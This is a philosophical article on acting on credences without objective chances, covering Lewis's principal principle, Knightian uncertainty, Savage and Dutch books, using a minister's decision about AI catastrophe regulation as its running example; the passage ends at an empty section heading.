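# Acting on credences when there are no objective chances: the principal principle and estimates of AI catastrophe

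## Credence, chance and expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose rationally when the outcome of an act is uncertain, scores each act by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are easy to find in roulette, but for many other events nobody knows an objective probability, and there may be none. AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), is an obvious candidate. People still hold opinions about how likely it is, some of them in percentages, and governments have to decide what to do about it. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed the principal principle, a rule that ties how strongly a person should believe an event will happen to the event's objective chance when she knows that chance. The dispute is over whether, and why,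 her belief can rationally guide a decision when she does not know the chance.

Suppose an urn holds three red balls for every black one, and a person who knows this can buy a bet that pays 1 unit if the next ball drawn is red. Three quarters of the balls are red, so any price below 0.75 is a good one. Now suppose a minister must decide whether to impose costly safety rules on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. She has no similar frequency to use, because humanity has not been through this before and she has no record of other civilisations that built such systems and either survived or did not. She can read the arguments, look at test results and ask people who work on the systems, and may come to think that catastrophe is unlikely but not negligible. She could express that opinion as a number, but it is not obvious that she should use it in her decision the way the bettor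 uses three quarters.

### Four meanings of "probability"

"Probability" has several meanings, and arguments about AI catastrophe often switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: a person's confidence, a physical feature of the world, and the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Relative frequency is one proposed analysis of the physical concept, but it needs separate treatment because people so often use it in place of the others.

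A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks it will probably rain in Canberra this week might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. A traditional way of measuring credence uses bets. Her credence is 0.7 if she would either buy or sell, for 0.7 units, a bet that pays 1 unit if it rains and nothing otherwise. This method works poorly for some propositions, including those about catastrophe. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, although he could not then have collected the money. Because of such cases, some philosophers define credence by the price a person considers fair, whether or not she would make the bet.

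An objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. The usual example is radioactive decay. A given radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. On one family of theories, a chance is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. On these theories, a single radium atom can have a chance of decaying even if no other radium atom exists.

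Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Geological and seismological data may make a major earthquake in California this decade probable, even if no Californian has thought about it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes evidential probability from both chance and credence. A proposed law of nature can be improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1, and evidence can count heavily against a hypothesis that everyone is irrationally certain of. Not all philosophers accept that such relations of support exist. Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s that he could not discern them and that other people disagreed about them.

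Relative frequency is a proportion, such as the number of heads in a run of tosses divided by the number of tosses. It is the easiest of the four to establish and the least useful for an event that can happen only once. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who took probabilities to be frequencies in endless sequences, accepted that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning at all. An analyst can try to use the frequency in some wider class, but then she must choose the class. A man's probability of reaching 80 depends on whether she counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

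Chance, frequency, evidential support and credence can all differ for the same coin. Suppose a coin is fair, so its chance of heads is 0.5, and it has just landed heads in nine of ten tosses, a frequency of 0.9. Those results and the coin's ordinary appearance might support heads on the next toss to a degree slightly above 0.5. A gambler who believes in winning streaks may have a credence of 0.95 that the next toss will land heads.

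### The formula and its missing input

Let an act A have possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₙ, exactly one of which will occur. Write P(oᵢ) for the probability of an outcome if the person does A, and U(oᵢ) for its utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is by her lights. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ) × U(oₙ)

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. According to the theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

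The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used an urn to show how much depends on the input probabilities. One man knows that the urn holds three red balls to one black. Another knows only that it holds balls of both colours. Each can buy, for 0.6 units, a bet that pays 1 unit on red. The informed man would gain 0.4 with probability 0.75 and lose 0.6 with probability 0.25. His expected utility is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so he should accept. If the ignorant man treats the colours as equally probable, his expected utility is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so he should decline. Both have applied the formula correctly. Knight thought one could say either that the probability is one half "to" the ignorant man, or that it is really three quarters and he does not know it. But Knight granted that if the man had to bet, he would have to act as though the chances were equal.

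The formula does not specify which of the four kinds of probability P should be. In the modern theory, which Ramsey began and the statistician Leonard Savage developed, P is the person's own credence. Both showed that if her preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can infer both her credences and her utilities from them. On this account she always has probabilities, whatever the world is like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it also becomes almost true by definition that probabilities should guide her choices, since they are already hers. It is harder to say whether they are a good guide. Orthodox subjective Bayesians, the most permissive school, require only that her credences obey the rules of probability and that she revise them in a set way as evidence comes in. Two ministers could start from different opinions, read the same reports, and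 end with credences in AI catastrophe of 0.001 and 0.5, and both would meet these requirements. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person's credence is, so at least one of the ministers has probably made a mistake.

### Risk and uncertainty

Economists usually approach the missing input through Knight's distinction between probability judgements according to their basis. Some rest on calculation from equally possible cases, as with a die. Others rest on statistics, as when a fire insurer knows the proportion of buildings that burn, although nobody would confidently name the "real" chance that a particular house burns on a particular day. Knight called the rest estimates, which have no valid basis for grouping instances. His example was a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer does some figuring, but his situation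 is so nearly unique that too few similar cases exist to tabulate.

Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". A business that faces risk can pool many ventures, or buy insurance from someone who does, and turn its losses into a regular cost. Uncertainty is hard to handle this way, and in Knight's theory it is the source of profit. An extinction risk falls under uncertainty, since we have only one planet and cannot pool its loss with others.

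For Knight, expected utility reasoning can still apply under uncertainty. He wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because the person puts his opinion in the form of a probability and feels towards it as he would towards any other. He then qualified this because people hardly ever treat a decision as wholly isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. A choice about human extinction looks very like that exception, so Knight offers doubtful support to anyone who wants to keep numbers out of it. But his reason is psychological, and the fact that people treat their opinions as probabilities does not show that they are right to do so.

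He also noticed that the manufacturer makes two judgements, an estimate of how the venture will go and an estimate of how far to trust that estimate, and acts on both. The expected utility formula leaves out the second judgement because it uses only one probability per outcome. A credence of one half in red counts the same whether it comes from an exact count of the balls or from complete ignorance of the numbers.

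John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction with examples closer to the minister's problem. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the time a new invention will take to become obsolete are all uncertain. On these matters, Keynes wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." Yet he said the need to act compels practical people to overlook this and behave as if they had a full list of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability and ready to be added up. Keynes described this habit without recommending it, and he criticized the economics of his day for hiding how little anyone knows about the future.

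Ramsey (1922) thought that Keynes made too much of the difficulty. Reviewing an earlier book in which Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, he traced part of the trouble to Keynes's assumption that some probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". No number suits that pair, but the example is weak evidence about propositions that do bear on each other. This reply helps the minister only partly. Test results and arguments about AI do bear on catastrophe, but it does not follow that they support it to any exact degree.

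### Three situations

When Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know", he could have meant that the coming war had a probability that nobody could discover, or that it had no probability at all. These two claims are easy to confuse, and arguments that hold for one may fail for the other.

Sometimes a person knows the chance, as when she has counted the balls and watched someone mix them. She is uncertain only about which ball will be drawn.

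Sometimes a chance exists but an agent does not know it. For example, if someone has already filled and sealed an urn, the proportion of red balls is fixed. The agent may know nothing about that proportion, or she may have glanced inside without time to count, which Knight treated as a separate case. Either way, she can have opinions about the proportion and can use them in forming her credence that a red ball will be drawn.

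Sometimes no objective chance exists. If von Mises was right that objective chances belong only to long sequences of events, then a one-off event has none, and there is no true value to ask for.

Knight pointed out that if determinism is true, men exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances would all die at once or all survive, and it would be pointless to talk of their "real" probability of death. He thought this did not fit experience, and concluded that games of chance involve real indeterminacy. A determinist can say either that every event has a chance of 0 or 1, in which case most chances are unknown, or that a deterministic world contains no chances at all. The minister may therefore be unsure both what the chance of AI catastrophe is and whether it has an objective chance at all.

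### A policy with a 2% threshold

A small example with invented numbers shows what hangs on the answer. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of utility. A policy would cost 10 units, whether or not the catastrophe comes, and would halve its probability from p to p/2. With no policy, the expected utility is

EU(no policy) = p × (−1,000) + (1 − p) × 0 = −1,000p

With the policy, the loss is 1,010 if the catastrophe happens anyway and 10 if it does not:

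EU(policy) = (p/2) × (−1,010) + (1 − p/2) × (−10) = −10 − 500p

The policy has the higher expected utility exactly when −10 − 500p > −1,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.02. At a probability of 2%, both options have an expected utility of −20. At 1%, the policy is worse (−15 against −10), and at 10% it is much better (−60 against −100).

The threshold depends on the numbers assumed. If the policy removed only a tenth of the probability, p would have to exceed 10% to justify it. If the policy still halved p but the catastrophe meant a loss of 100,000 units, any p above 0.02% would be enough. Assuming that the policy halves p also introduces a second probability, and a person with no chance to rely on for p has none for p/2 either. The example still isolates the problem. A minister should adopt the policy if she puts p at 5%, but not if she puts it at 1%. If all she can honestly say is that p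 lies somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, the formula doesn't settle what she should do until she, or some further rule, narrows the range.

There are four main positions on what she may do about p. One is that she may use her own credence, because a decision requires only a degree of belief that fits her evidence, even if no objective chance underlies it. A stricter view is that only a known chance justifies an exact credence, so without one her credence should be a range of values. Some philosophers argue that the principal principle, together with modest further assumptions, requires equal credence in possibilities that her evidence does not distinguish. Some critics of AI forecasting hold that estimates of AI catastrophe have too little support for a government to base policy on them, whatever a private person may believe.

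## What the principal principle requires and where it is silent

Almost everyone agrees that if a person is sure a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else relevant, she should believe to degree 0.5 that it will land heads. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, generalised this judgement into the principal principle. Combined with probability theory, the principle also constrains what she should believe when a chance exists but she does not know it. It does not constrain what she should believe about an event that has no objective chance.

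### The formula

Let X be a proposition, for example that a coin tossed at noon lands heads. Let Ch(X) = x be the proposition that the chance of X at some stated time is x, and let E be any further evidence compatible with it. The principal principle is

P(X | Ch(X) = x, E) = x, provided that E is admissible.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the degree of belief in X given that its chance is x and that E is true. P is a reasonable initial credence function, which gives the credences a reasonable person would have before she had any evidence. Her present credences, written Cr, are P given all her evidence. Lewis required P to obey the laws of probability and to give no possible proposition a credence of zero, because someone who started at zero would never come to believe the proposition, whatever she learned. He admitted that he could not say in general what else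 makes an initial function reasonable.

Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, showed that applying the formula to present credences instead of initial ones, an easy mistake, leads to contradiction. Suppose someone has watched the coin land heads and knows that the chance beforehand was 0.5. If the formula applied to her present credences, her credence in heads given that chance would have to be 0.5. But she is already certain of heads, so it must be 1. The original formula avoids this contradiction because P, the initial credence function, doesn't include what she learned from watching the toss. Meacham points out that Lewis used the faulty version in a later paper.

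The x in the formula stands for a particular number, so the principle does not require anyone to match a chance she knows nothing about. If a coin has a hidden bias that nobody could have suspected, a credence of 0.5 in heads may be reasonable. Similarly, if the objective chance of AI catastrophe were 20%, a person with a credence of 1% might still obey the principle. She would be badly wrong about the chance, but the formula only connects her opinion about the outcome with her opinion about the chance.

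### Admissible evidence and the crystal ball

Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. Lewis imagined a coin with an off-centre weight that had landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, while thousands of tosses of duplicates had given about 90% heads. This would normally persuade anyone that the coin favours heads. But Lewis held that if a person somehow remains sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, her credence in heads should stay at 0.5, because the record is relevant only as evidence about the chance. He accepted that it may be unreasonable for her to remain sure, but thought it still made sense to ask what she should believe about the toss if she does.

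Suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. Her credence should rise to nearly 100%, although the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome.

Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that facts about history up to the time in question and facts about how chances depend on history are generally admissible. Information about later chances is often inadmissible. In his example, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00, choosing each turn by tossing a coin, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed and the chance has fallen to 26%. Anyone told at 11:00 about that fall would learn that she was going to have bad luck.

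A crystal ball is the standard example of inadmissible evidence. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (Meacham 2005) describes one that reliably depicts the future and shows a coin landing heads. A person who sees this should be nearly certain of heads, even if she thinks the coin is fair. In his later paper, however, Meacham argues, following Ned Hall, that a truly infallible ball would change the chance itself. Once the ball has shown heads, the past guarantees heads, so the chance of heads is 1. If the ball is fallible but she is certain that it is not, she is certain of heads while believing that the chance of heads is 0.5, and Meacham thinks she is irrational. He concludes that crystal balls give us no reason to add an admissibility clause, although he thinks Lewis's first formula needs one for other reasons.

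This dispute matters little for AI catastrophe, because nobody has information from the future. Test results, accidents and the history of earlier technologies are facts about the past, so they are admissible by Lewis's standard. This evidence matters a great deal because we don't know the chance of catastrophe; if we did, we would learn nothing more from it about whether catastrophe will happen.

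### Chances that exist but are unknown

Suppose X certainly has a chance, but a person is unsure which of several values it takes. Exactly one of the hypotheses Ch(X) = x is true. By the laws of probability, her credence in X is the sum, over all these hypotheses, of her credence in X given the hypothesis multiplied by her credence in the hypothesis:

Cr(X) = Σ Cr(X | Ch(X) = x) · Cr(Ch(X) = x)

If she has no inadmissible evidence, the principal principle requires each Cr(X | Ch(X) = x) to equal x. Putting x in its place gives the expected-chance rule:

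Cr(X) = Σ x · Cr(Ch(X) = x)

In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 0.27 that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35%, and 0.51 that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62, and she should use that credence when betting if she follows expected utility theory. This is so even though she is certain that the coin's chance of heads is not 62%, since she considers only the other three values possible.

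The weights change as she learns. Suppose she begins with equal credence that the chance of heads is 50% and that it is 80%, so her credence in heads is 0.65. She then sees eight heads in ten tosses, which has a probability of about 0.30 if the chance is 80% and about 0.04 if it is 50%. Her credence in the 80% hypothesis should rise to about 0.87, and her credence that the next toss lands heads to about 0.76. Lewis showed that, unless a person starts out hopelessly biased, enough tosses will bring most of her credence close to the observed frequency. Nobody can run such trials on the survival of humanity, so a minister weighing hypotheses about the chance of AI catastrophe has to get her weights some other way.

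### When there may be no chance

The expected-chance rule assumes that X has a chance. Lewis had no definite reason to think that any proposition lacks one, but out of caution he did not assume that every proposition has one. According to Meacham, Lewis later explained that his caution was about a mathematical point, and that he did not expect chances to cover notably fewer propositions than an ideal person's credences do. However, Meacham notes that the probabilities of classical statistical mechanics, which explains why ice melts in hot water, are undefined for some propositions.

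A minister may reasonably be unsure whether AI catastrophe has a chance. Let X now be the proposition that the catastrophe happens, and let N be the proposition that X has no chance. Either X has some chance x or N is true, and these possibilities exclude one another. The same law of probability as before gives

Cr(X) = Σ Cr(X | Ch(X) = x) · Cr(Ch(X) = x) + Cr(X | N) · Cr(N)

and the principal principle again lets her replace each Cr(X | Ch(X) = x) with x:

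Cr(X) = Σ x · Cr(Ch(X) = x) + Cr(X | N) · Cr(N)

She can't do the same with Cr(X | N), her credence in catastrophe given that it has no objective chance. Each instance of the principle that concerns X assumes that X has some particular chance, and N is incompatible with all of those assumptions. Suppose she obeys the principle and then changes Cr(X | N), but keeps her credence in N and all her opinions about the other cases. Her credence in X given each possible chance stays the same, so she still obeys the principle as it applies to X.

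The chances of other propositions can still limit her credence in X indirectly. If X could happen only if a certain fair coin landed heads, her credence in X could not exceed 0.5. This does not help much with AI catastrophe unless someone finds a necessary condition for it whose chance we know.

Suppose the minister has a credence of 0.4 that AI catastrophe has a chance, split evenly between a chance of 1% and a chance of 5%. Her credence in N is then 0.6, and

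Cr(X) = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × Cr(X | N) = 0.012 + 0.6 × Cr(X | N)

| Credence in catastrophe, given that it has no chance | Overall credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 31.2% |
| 100% | 61.2% |

Her overall credence may lie anywhere from 1.2% to 61.2%, though Lewis's ban on zero credences excludes the two endpoints. This range is 60 percentage points wide, which equals her credence that there is no objective chance.

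If she ignored N and used the 3% average of the two possible chances, she would be assuming that catastrophe is also 3% likely if it has no chance, and the principle gives her no reason to think so. The policy in the earlier example is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2%. On her present figures, she should adopt it if her credence in catastrophe given N is above about 1.3%, and otherwise reject it.

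It does not always do so. If her credence that a chance exists were above two thirds, and still split evenly between 1% and 5%, those hypotheses alone would contribute more than 2% to her credence in the event, and she should adopt the policy whatever she thought about N. How much the principle's silence matters depends on how confident she is that the event has a chance.

### From belief to action

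The principal principle is about belief and does not mention acts or utilities, so a person could obey it and still have no idea whether to bet on a coin toss. Lewis connected credence to action much as Ramsey had, by tying a person's credences to her dispositions to act. On this view, her opinions about chance shape her credences, and her credences shape what she does. Credences about chanceless events also shape what she does, but this doesn't settle whether they ought to.

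Richard Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a guide to life*, starts from action instead. His paper, which appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* (volume 122, issue 5, pages 197–230), defends a principle that he calls Choice from Chance. Suppose two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one good (G) and one bad, and you know the chance of G given each act. Then you should choose act A over act A* exactly when

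Ch(G | A) > Ch(G | A*)

For instance, suppose you can pay $5 to bet either that rainfall next month will exceed 5 millimetres or that it won't, and a winning bet pays $10. If the chance that rainfall will exceed 5 millimetres is above one half, you should bet that it will. This does not depend on your credence, and you need not put a number on how much you want the money.

Bradley proves that this principle implies a version of Lewis's. Suppose you are certain of the chances. Take any two propositions E and F, and compare a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if E is true with a bet that pays 1 unit if F is true. Both pay nothing otherwise, and placing a bet does not affect whether E or F is true. By Choice from Chance, the bet on E is at least as good as the bet on F exactly when

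Ch(E) ≥ Ch(F)

Bradley then brings in a premise that he calls Expectationalism, which is that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from your own credences on the supposition that you perform it. The expected utility of a bet that pays 1 unit on E is just your credence in E. By this premise, the bet on E is at least as good exactly when

Cr(E) ≥ Cr(F)

Both conditions describe the same preference, so your credences must rank propositions in the same order as the chances do.

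To show that the numbers are also the same, Bradley further assumes that we can always divide propositions more finely. For example, three tosses of a fair coin have eight possible results with equal chances, so you must give each a credence of 1/8. If rain has a chance between 5/8 and 6/8, it ranks above any five of these results and below any six, so your credence in rain must also lie between 5/8 and 6/8. With more tosses, we can make this range as small as we like.

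The proof is a strong argument for anyone who already accepts expected utility theory. It can't show that credences should guide choice, because one of its premises, Expectationalism, assumes that they should. Someone who doubts that a minister should act on her credence in a catastrophe when there are no objective chances could accept Choice from Chance and reject Expectationalism, at least in such cases.

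Choice from Chance applies only when you are certain of the chances. When you are not, Bradley would have you calculate an act's expected utility under each hypothesis about the chances, then average the results, weighted by your credence in each hypothesis. This is the expected-chance rule applied to acts. In his framework, only some of the propositions that people can have beliefs about have chances, and the theorem covers only those. So it constrains the minister's credence given N no more than Lewis's formula does.

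Later in the paper, Bradley asks why we should let chances guide our choices at all. He answers that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one, and that the chance of an outcome given an act measures how effective the act is in bringing it about. Some philosophers will doubt the second claim, because correlations can mislead. Bradley discusses Robert Nozick's example in which people who have inherited a fatal disease also tend to become academics. It would be silly to avoid an academic career for that reason, since the choice cannot affect what you have inherited. Bradley replies that whether you have the disease is already settled when you choose, so your chance of a long life is the same whichever career you choose, even though the frequency of long lives differs between careers. He concludes that once we know the chances, an act's value as a cause of good outcomes is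 the same as its value as evidence of them.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a counterexample to Bradley. Armour improves your chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle who is never wrong tells you that you will either survive without armour or die wearing it. It seems you should go without armour, even though wearing it gives you the better chance. Bradley replies, much as Meacham does about the crystal ball, that if you can be certain of what the oracle tells you, your chance of surviving in armour is zero.

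Bradley also argues that Lewis was wrong to think that a principle about belief could capture everything we know about chance, because we also know that we should want good outcomes to have a higher chance. But the proof does not settle which principle explains the other. Bradley grants that someone could accept all his theorems and still think that we should act on chances partly because our beliefs should match them.

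Even when we know all the chances, we need a further assumption to get from the principal principle to expected utility. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) consider one such assumption, Chance Neutrality, which says that once we hold fixed whether something happens, we should not care what its chance was. They prove that the principal principle and Chance Neutrality together imply that the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each weighted by its chance. But they argue that rationality does not require Chance Neutrality. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. A doctor who tosses a coin for it may think it matters that the loser had a chance, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

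### Why defer to chance?

Lewis treated his readers' agreement as evidence for the principal principle, rather than arguing for it. He asked them what they would believe about various coins and hoped they would find his answers obviously right.

The principal principle cannot be justified simply by saying that people who bet in line with the chances do better in the long run, because they are not certain to. A person can bet on a fair coin at excellent odds and lose a thousand times in a row. Such a run has a very small chance, but to conclude from this that she should not expect it, we need something like the principal principle. In *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World* (1999), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that every attempt to justify the principle meets the same difficulty as attempts to justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past,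 and concluded that we will not find a justification.

Pettigrew (2012), in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, tried to justify it by appeal to accuracy. In that paper, credences are more accurate the closer they are to the objective chances. He showed that if someone's credences violate the principle, some other set of credences is closer to the chances, whichever of the possible chances are the true ones. In a later book he objected that chances only summarise the truth and lose information about it. There he measured accuracy by closeness to the truth itself, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance. Suppose a basketball player has a 40% chance of making a shot, and a spectator who knows this is nonetheless 90% confident that she will make it. If she does, his inaccuracy is 0.1² = 0.01, and if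 she misses, it is 0.9² = 0.81. Weighted by the chances, his expected inaccuracy is

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49

A credence of 0.4 would have an expected inaccuracy of only 0.24, the lowest possible. Pettigrew's rule in the book is roughly that a set of credences is irrational if some other set has a lower expected inaccuracy according to every possible chance function. He proved that anyone who violates a principle close to Lewis's breaks this rule.

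In *Chance, Credence and Circles*, Cariani (2016) objects that the rule may assume too much of what Pettigrew wants to prove. If the spectator calculates expected inaccuracy from his own credence of 0.9, as orthodox expected utility theory requires, he gets 0.09 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.34 for a credence of 0.4, so by his own calculation he should not change his mind. To persuade him, we have to insist that the chances take priority over his credences, which is close to what he denies. Pettigrew conceded, in a passage that Cariani quotes, that the argument will not satisfy someone "not already convinced that we should defer to chances in some way."

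The objection is fair, but the later argument is still of some use, because someone who already gives chances a little weight can learn from it that she should defer to them completely. Neither argument extends to chanceless events. If X has no chance, a credence in X can't be close to its chance, and we can't calculate the credence's chance-weighted inaccuracy.

Physics has not supplied an uncontested justification either. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Working within this interpretation, the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace derived the usual quantum probabilities from principles of rational choice. Wallace and Simon Saunders took this to show why credences should match quantum chances. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem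 and the Principal Principle*, argue that the derivation does not show this. They also doubt that objective chances exist, and remark that philosophers widely assume the existence of such chances before making clear what they are.

Another approach defines chance in a way that explains why it should guide our credences. In *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, Bradley proposes that the chances are the credences of a perfect reasoner who knows all the relevant facts about the past and present. If so, we should defer to them for the same reason we defer to a better-informed expert. This explanation works only if we accept his account of chance.

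If Strevens is right, nobody has given a non-circular proof that we should act on known chances, yet we rely on them all the time. So if a critic complains that the minister has no such proof for acting on a credence with no chance behind it, the same complaint applies to known chances. The comparison is limited, though, because people agree about the fair coin and disagree widely about AI catastrophe.

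### Chances that undermine themselves

The principle also conflicts with theories that make chances depend on the overall pattern of events. Suppose a world contains only four coin tosses, and the chance of heads on each is the proportion of heads among the four. If two land heads, the chance of heads on each toss is 0.5, so the chance of four heads is 1/16. But if all four had landed heads, the chance of heads on each toss would have been 1. Four heads is therefore impossible given that the chance is 0.5, so a person's credence in it, given that chance, should be 0, but the principal principle requires it to be 1/16.

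*Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) calls a chance function self-undermining if it gives a probability of less than 1 to the proposition that it is the correct one. Lewis saw this problem in 1980, and it troubled him because he wanted to believe that particular events fix all the other facts about the world. He later adopted a modified principle. Roughly, our credence in X should equal the chance of X given that the theory of chance is true, which is 0 in the example. The philosopher Jenann Ismael suggests in *In Defense of IP* that we should not extend chance functions to propositions about chance at all. Neither proposal specifies what credence to have in an event that has no objective chance.

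### Credences that no chance supports

The principle specifies what to believe about X given that X has a certain chance, but it does not forbid beliefs about X when X has no objective chance. Lewis's theory needs credences that do not come from chances. His initial credence function covers every proposition, whether or not it has a chance. In his example of the coin with an unknown bias, the person has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, and that 0.27 is not the chance that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who uses the expected-chance rule relies on credences of this kind, so she can't consistently reject them all just because they don't correspond to chances.

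The principle doesn't support them either. On the figures above, a minister whose overall credence in AI catastrophe is 0.3 must have a credence of 0.48 in it given that it lacks an objective chance. A colleague with the same opinions about the possible chances could have a conditional credence of 0.001 instead, and both would obey the principle. Lewis considered whether restricted principles of indifference might narrow the range of reasonable initial credences, but noted that we can't obey too many of them at once. Unless the principal principle itself leads to equal credences, as some philosophers argue, the minister has to defend her 0.48 with evidence about AI. A critic who rejects it merely because the catastrophe lacks an objective chance needs the further premise that only chances can justify an exact credence.

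## The case for acting on credences without chances

Subjectivists reject that premise. They hold that a credence is a person's own opinion, which shows in what she would choose, and that it has to fit her other opinions rather than match a chance. Frank Ramsey worked out this theory in 1926. According to *The subjective theory*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had written out a similar one by April 1928 and published first, because Ramsey's paper appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti did not believe in objective chances at all. If he was right, there is no objective chance that a coin will land heads either, and AI catastrophe is not a special case. But a subjectivist can accept chances where physics supplies them and still hold that a person may act on a credence without one.

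### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a minister has a credence of 0.3 that an international treaty on AI will be in force by 2030 and a credence of 0.8 that none will be, and she will buy or sell bets at prices that match these credences. She pays 0.30 for a bet that returns 1 if a treaty is in force by then, and 0.80 for a bet that returns 1 if none is. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she spends 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whether or not there is a treaty.

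Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her two credences added up to 0.9 instead, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 0.90 and collect 1. With credences of 0.3 and 0.7, the pair costs exactly what it returns. De Finetti proved, without assuming anything about chances, that if a person will buy or sell any bet at a price equal to her credence, someone can build a Dutch book against her exactly when her credences break the laws of probability.

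Real people rarely meet such bookmakers. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) discuss a related trick, the money pump. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a pays a little for each swap and ends up with what she started with, minus the money. They argue that she would notice long before she went bankrupt, and that the trick works only on people who fail to foresee the later trades. The minister could likewise look at both bets together and turn them down.

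The subjectivist can answer that the loss matters only as a sign of inconsistency. Together the two bets are certain to pay 1, yet the minister values them at 1.10 and the same payment in cash at 1. Those valuations are inconsistent even if nobody exploits them. Ramsey moved towards this reading in his 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaces the psychological account of credence in his earlier paper with a consistency condition on people who maximise expected utility.

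The argument still assumes that she would buy and sell each bet at the same price. Suppose she would pay at most 0.20 for the bet on A and sell it for no less than 0.40, and that her limits for the bet on not-A are 0.60 and 0.80. Buying both bets costs her at most 0.80, and selling both brings in at least 1.20, so nobody can use them to guarantee her a loss. The possibility of a Dutch book is therefore a reason to make exact credences coherent, but not to have them in the first place.

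### What Savage assumed and proved

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem goes further by deriving both credences and utilities from preferences. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, defines its terms. A state is a way the world might turn out, a consequence is something a person cares about, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage assumes that the person has preferences over all acts, including many she could never perform, and that these preferences obey several axioms.

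One axiom requires the agent's preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if she likes act f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, then she likes f at least as much as h. Completeness means that for any two acts, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no view.

According to the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts should not depend on what happens in states where both have the same consequences. Suppose the minister prefers licensing AI companies to letting them report voluntarily, and that both policies would waste £1 million if progress in AI stalled. If she learns that both would waste £5 million in that case, her preference should not change, because the policies still differ only in the other states.

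Under further axioms, she never prefers an act that is worse in every state, and the size of the prize does not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. A more technical axiom is, roughly, that she can divide the states as finely as she likes and that no consequence is infinitely good or bad, so anyone who thinks human extinction is infinitely bad violates it.

The proof starts by defining event A as more probable than B, for her, if she would rather win a prize on A than the same prize on B. Savage then divides the states into many events that she finds equally probable. If there are 1,000 of them, each must have a probability of 0.001. An event that contains 34 of these events and fits inside 35 must have a probability between 0.034 and 0.035, and finer divisions narrow this down to a single number. Her preferences between gambles then fix the utilities, by a method due to John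 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If she is indifferent between keeping her job and a gamble with a 90% probability of promotion and a 10% probability of dismissal, then the utility of keeping her job is nine tenths of the way from that of dismissal to that of promotion.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The theorem derives her probabilities from a complete set of preferences, rather than deriving her preferences from her probabilities. In practice, once she has settled some of her preferences, she can use the axioms to work out others.

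### Using known chances as a ruler

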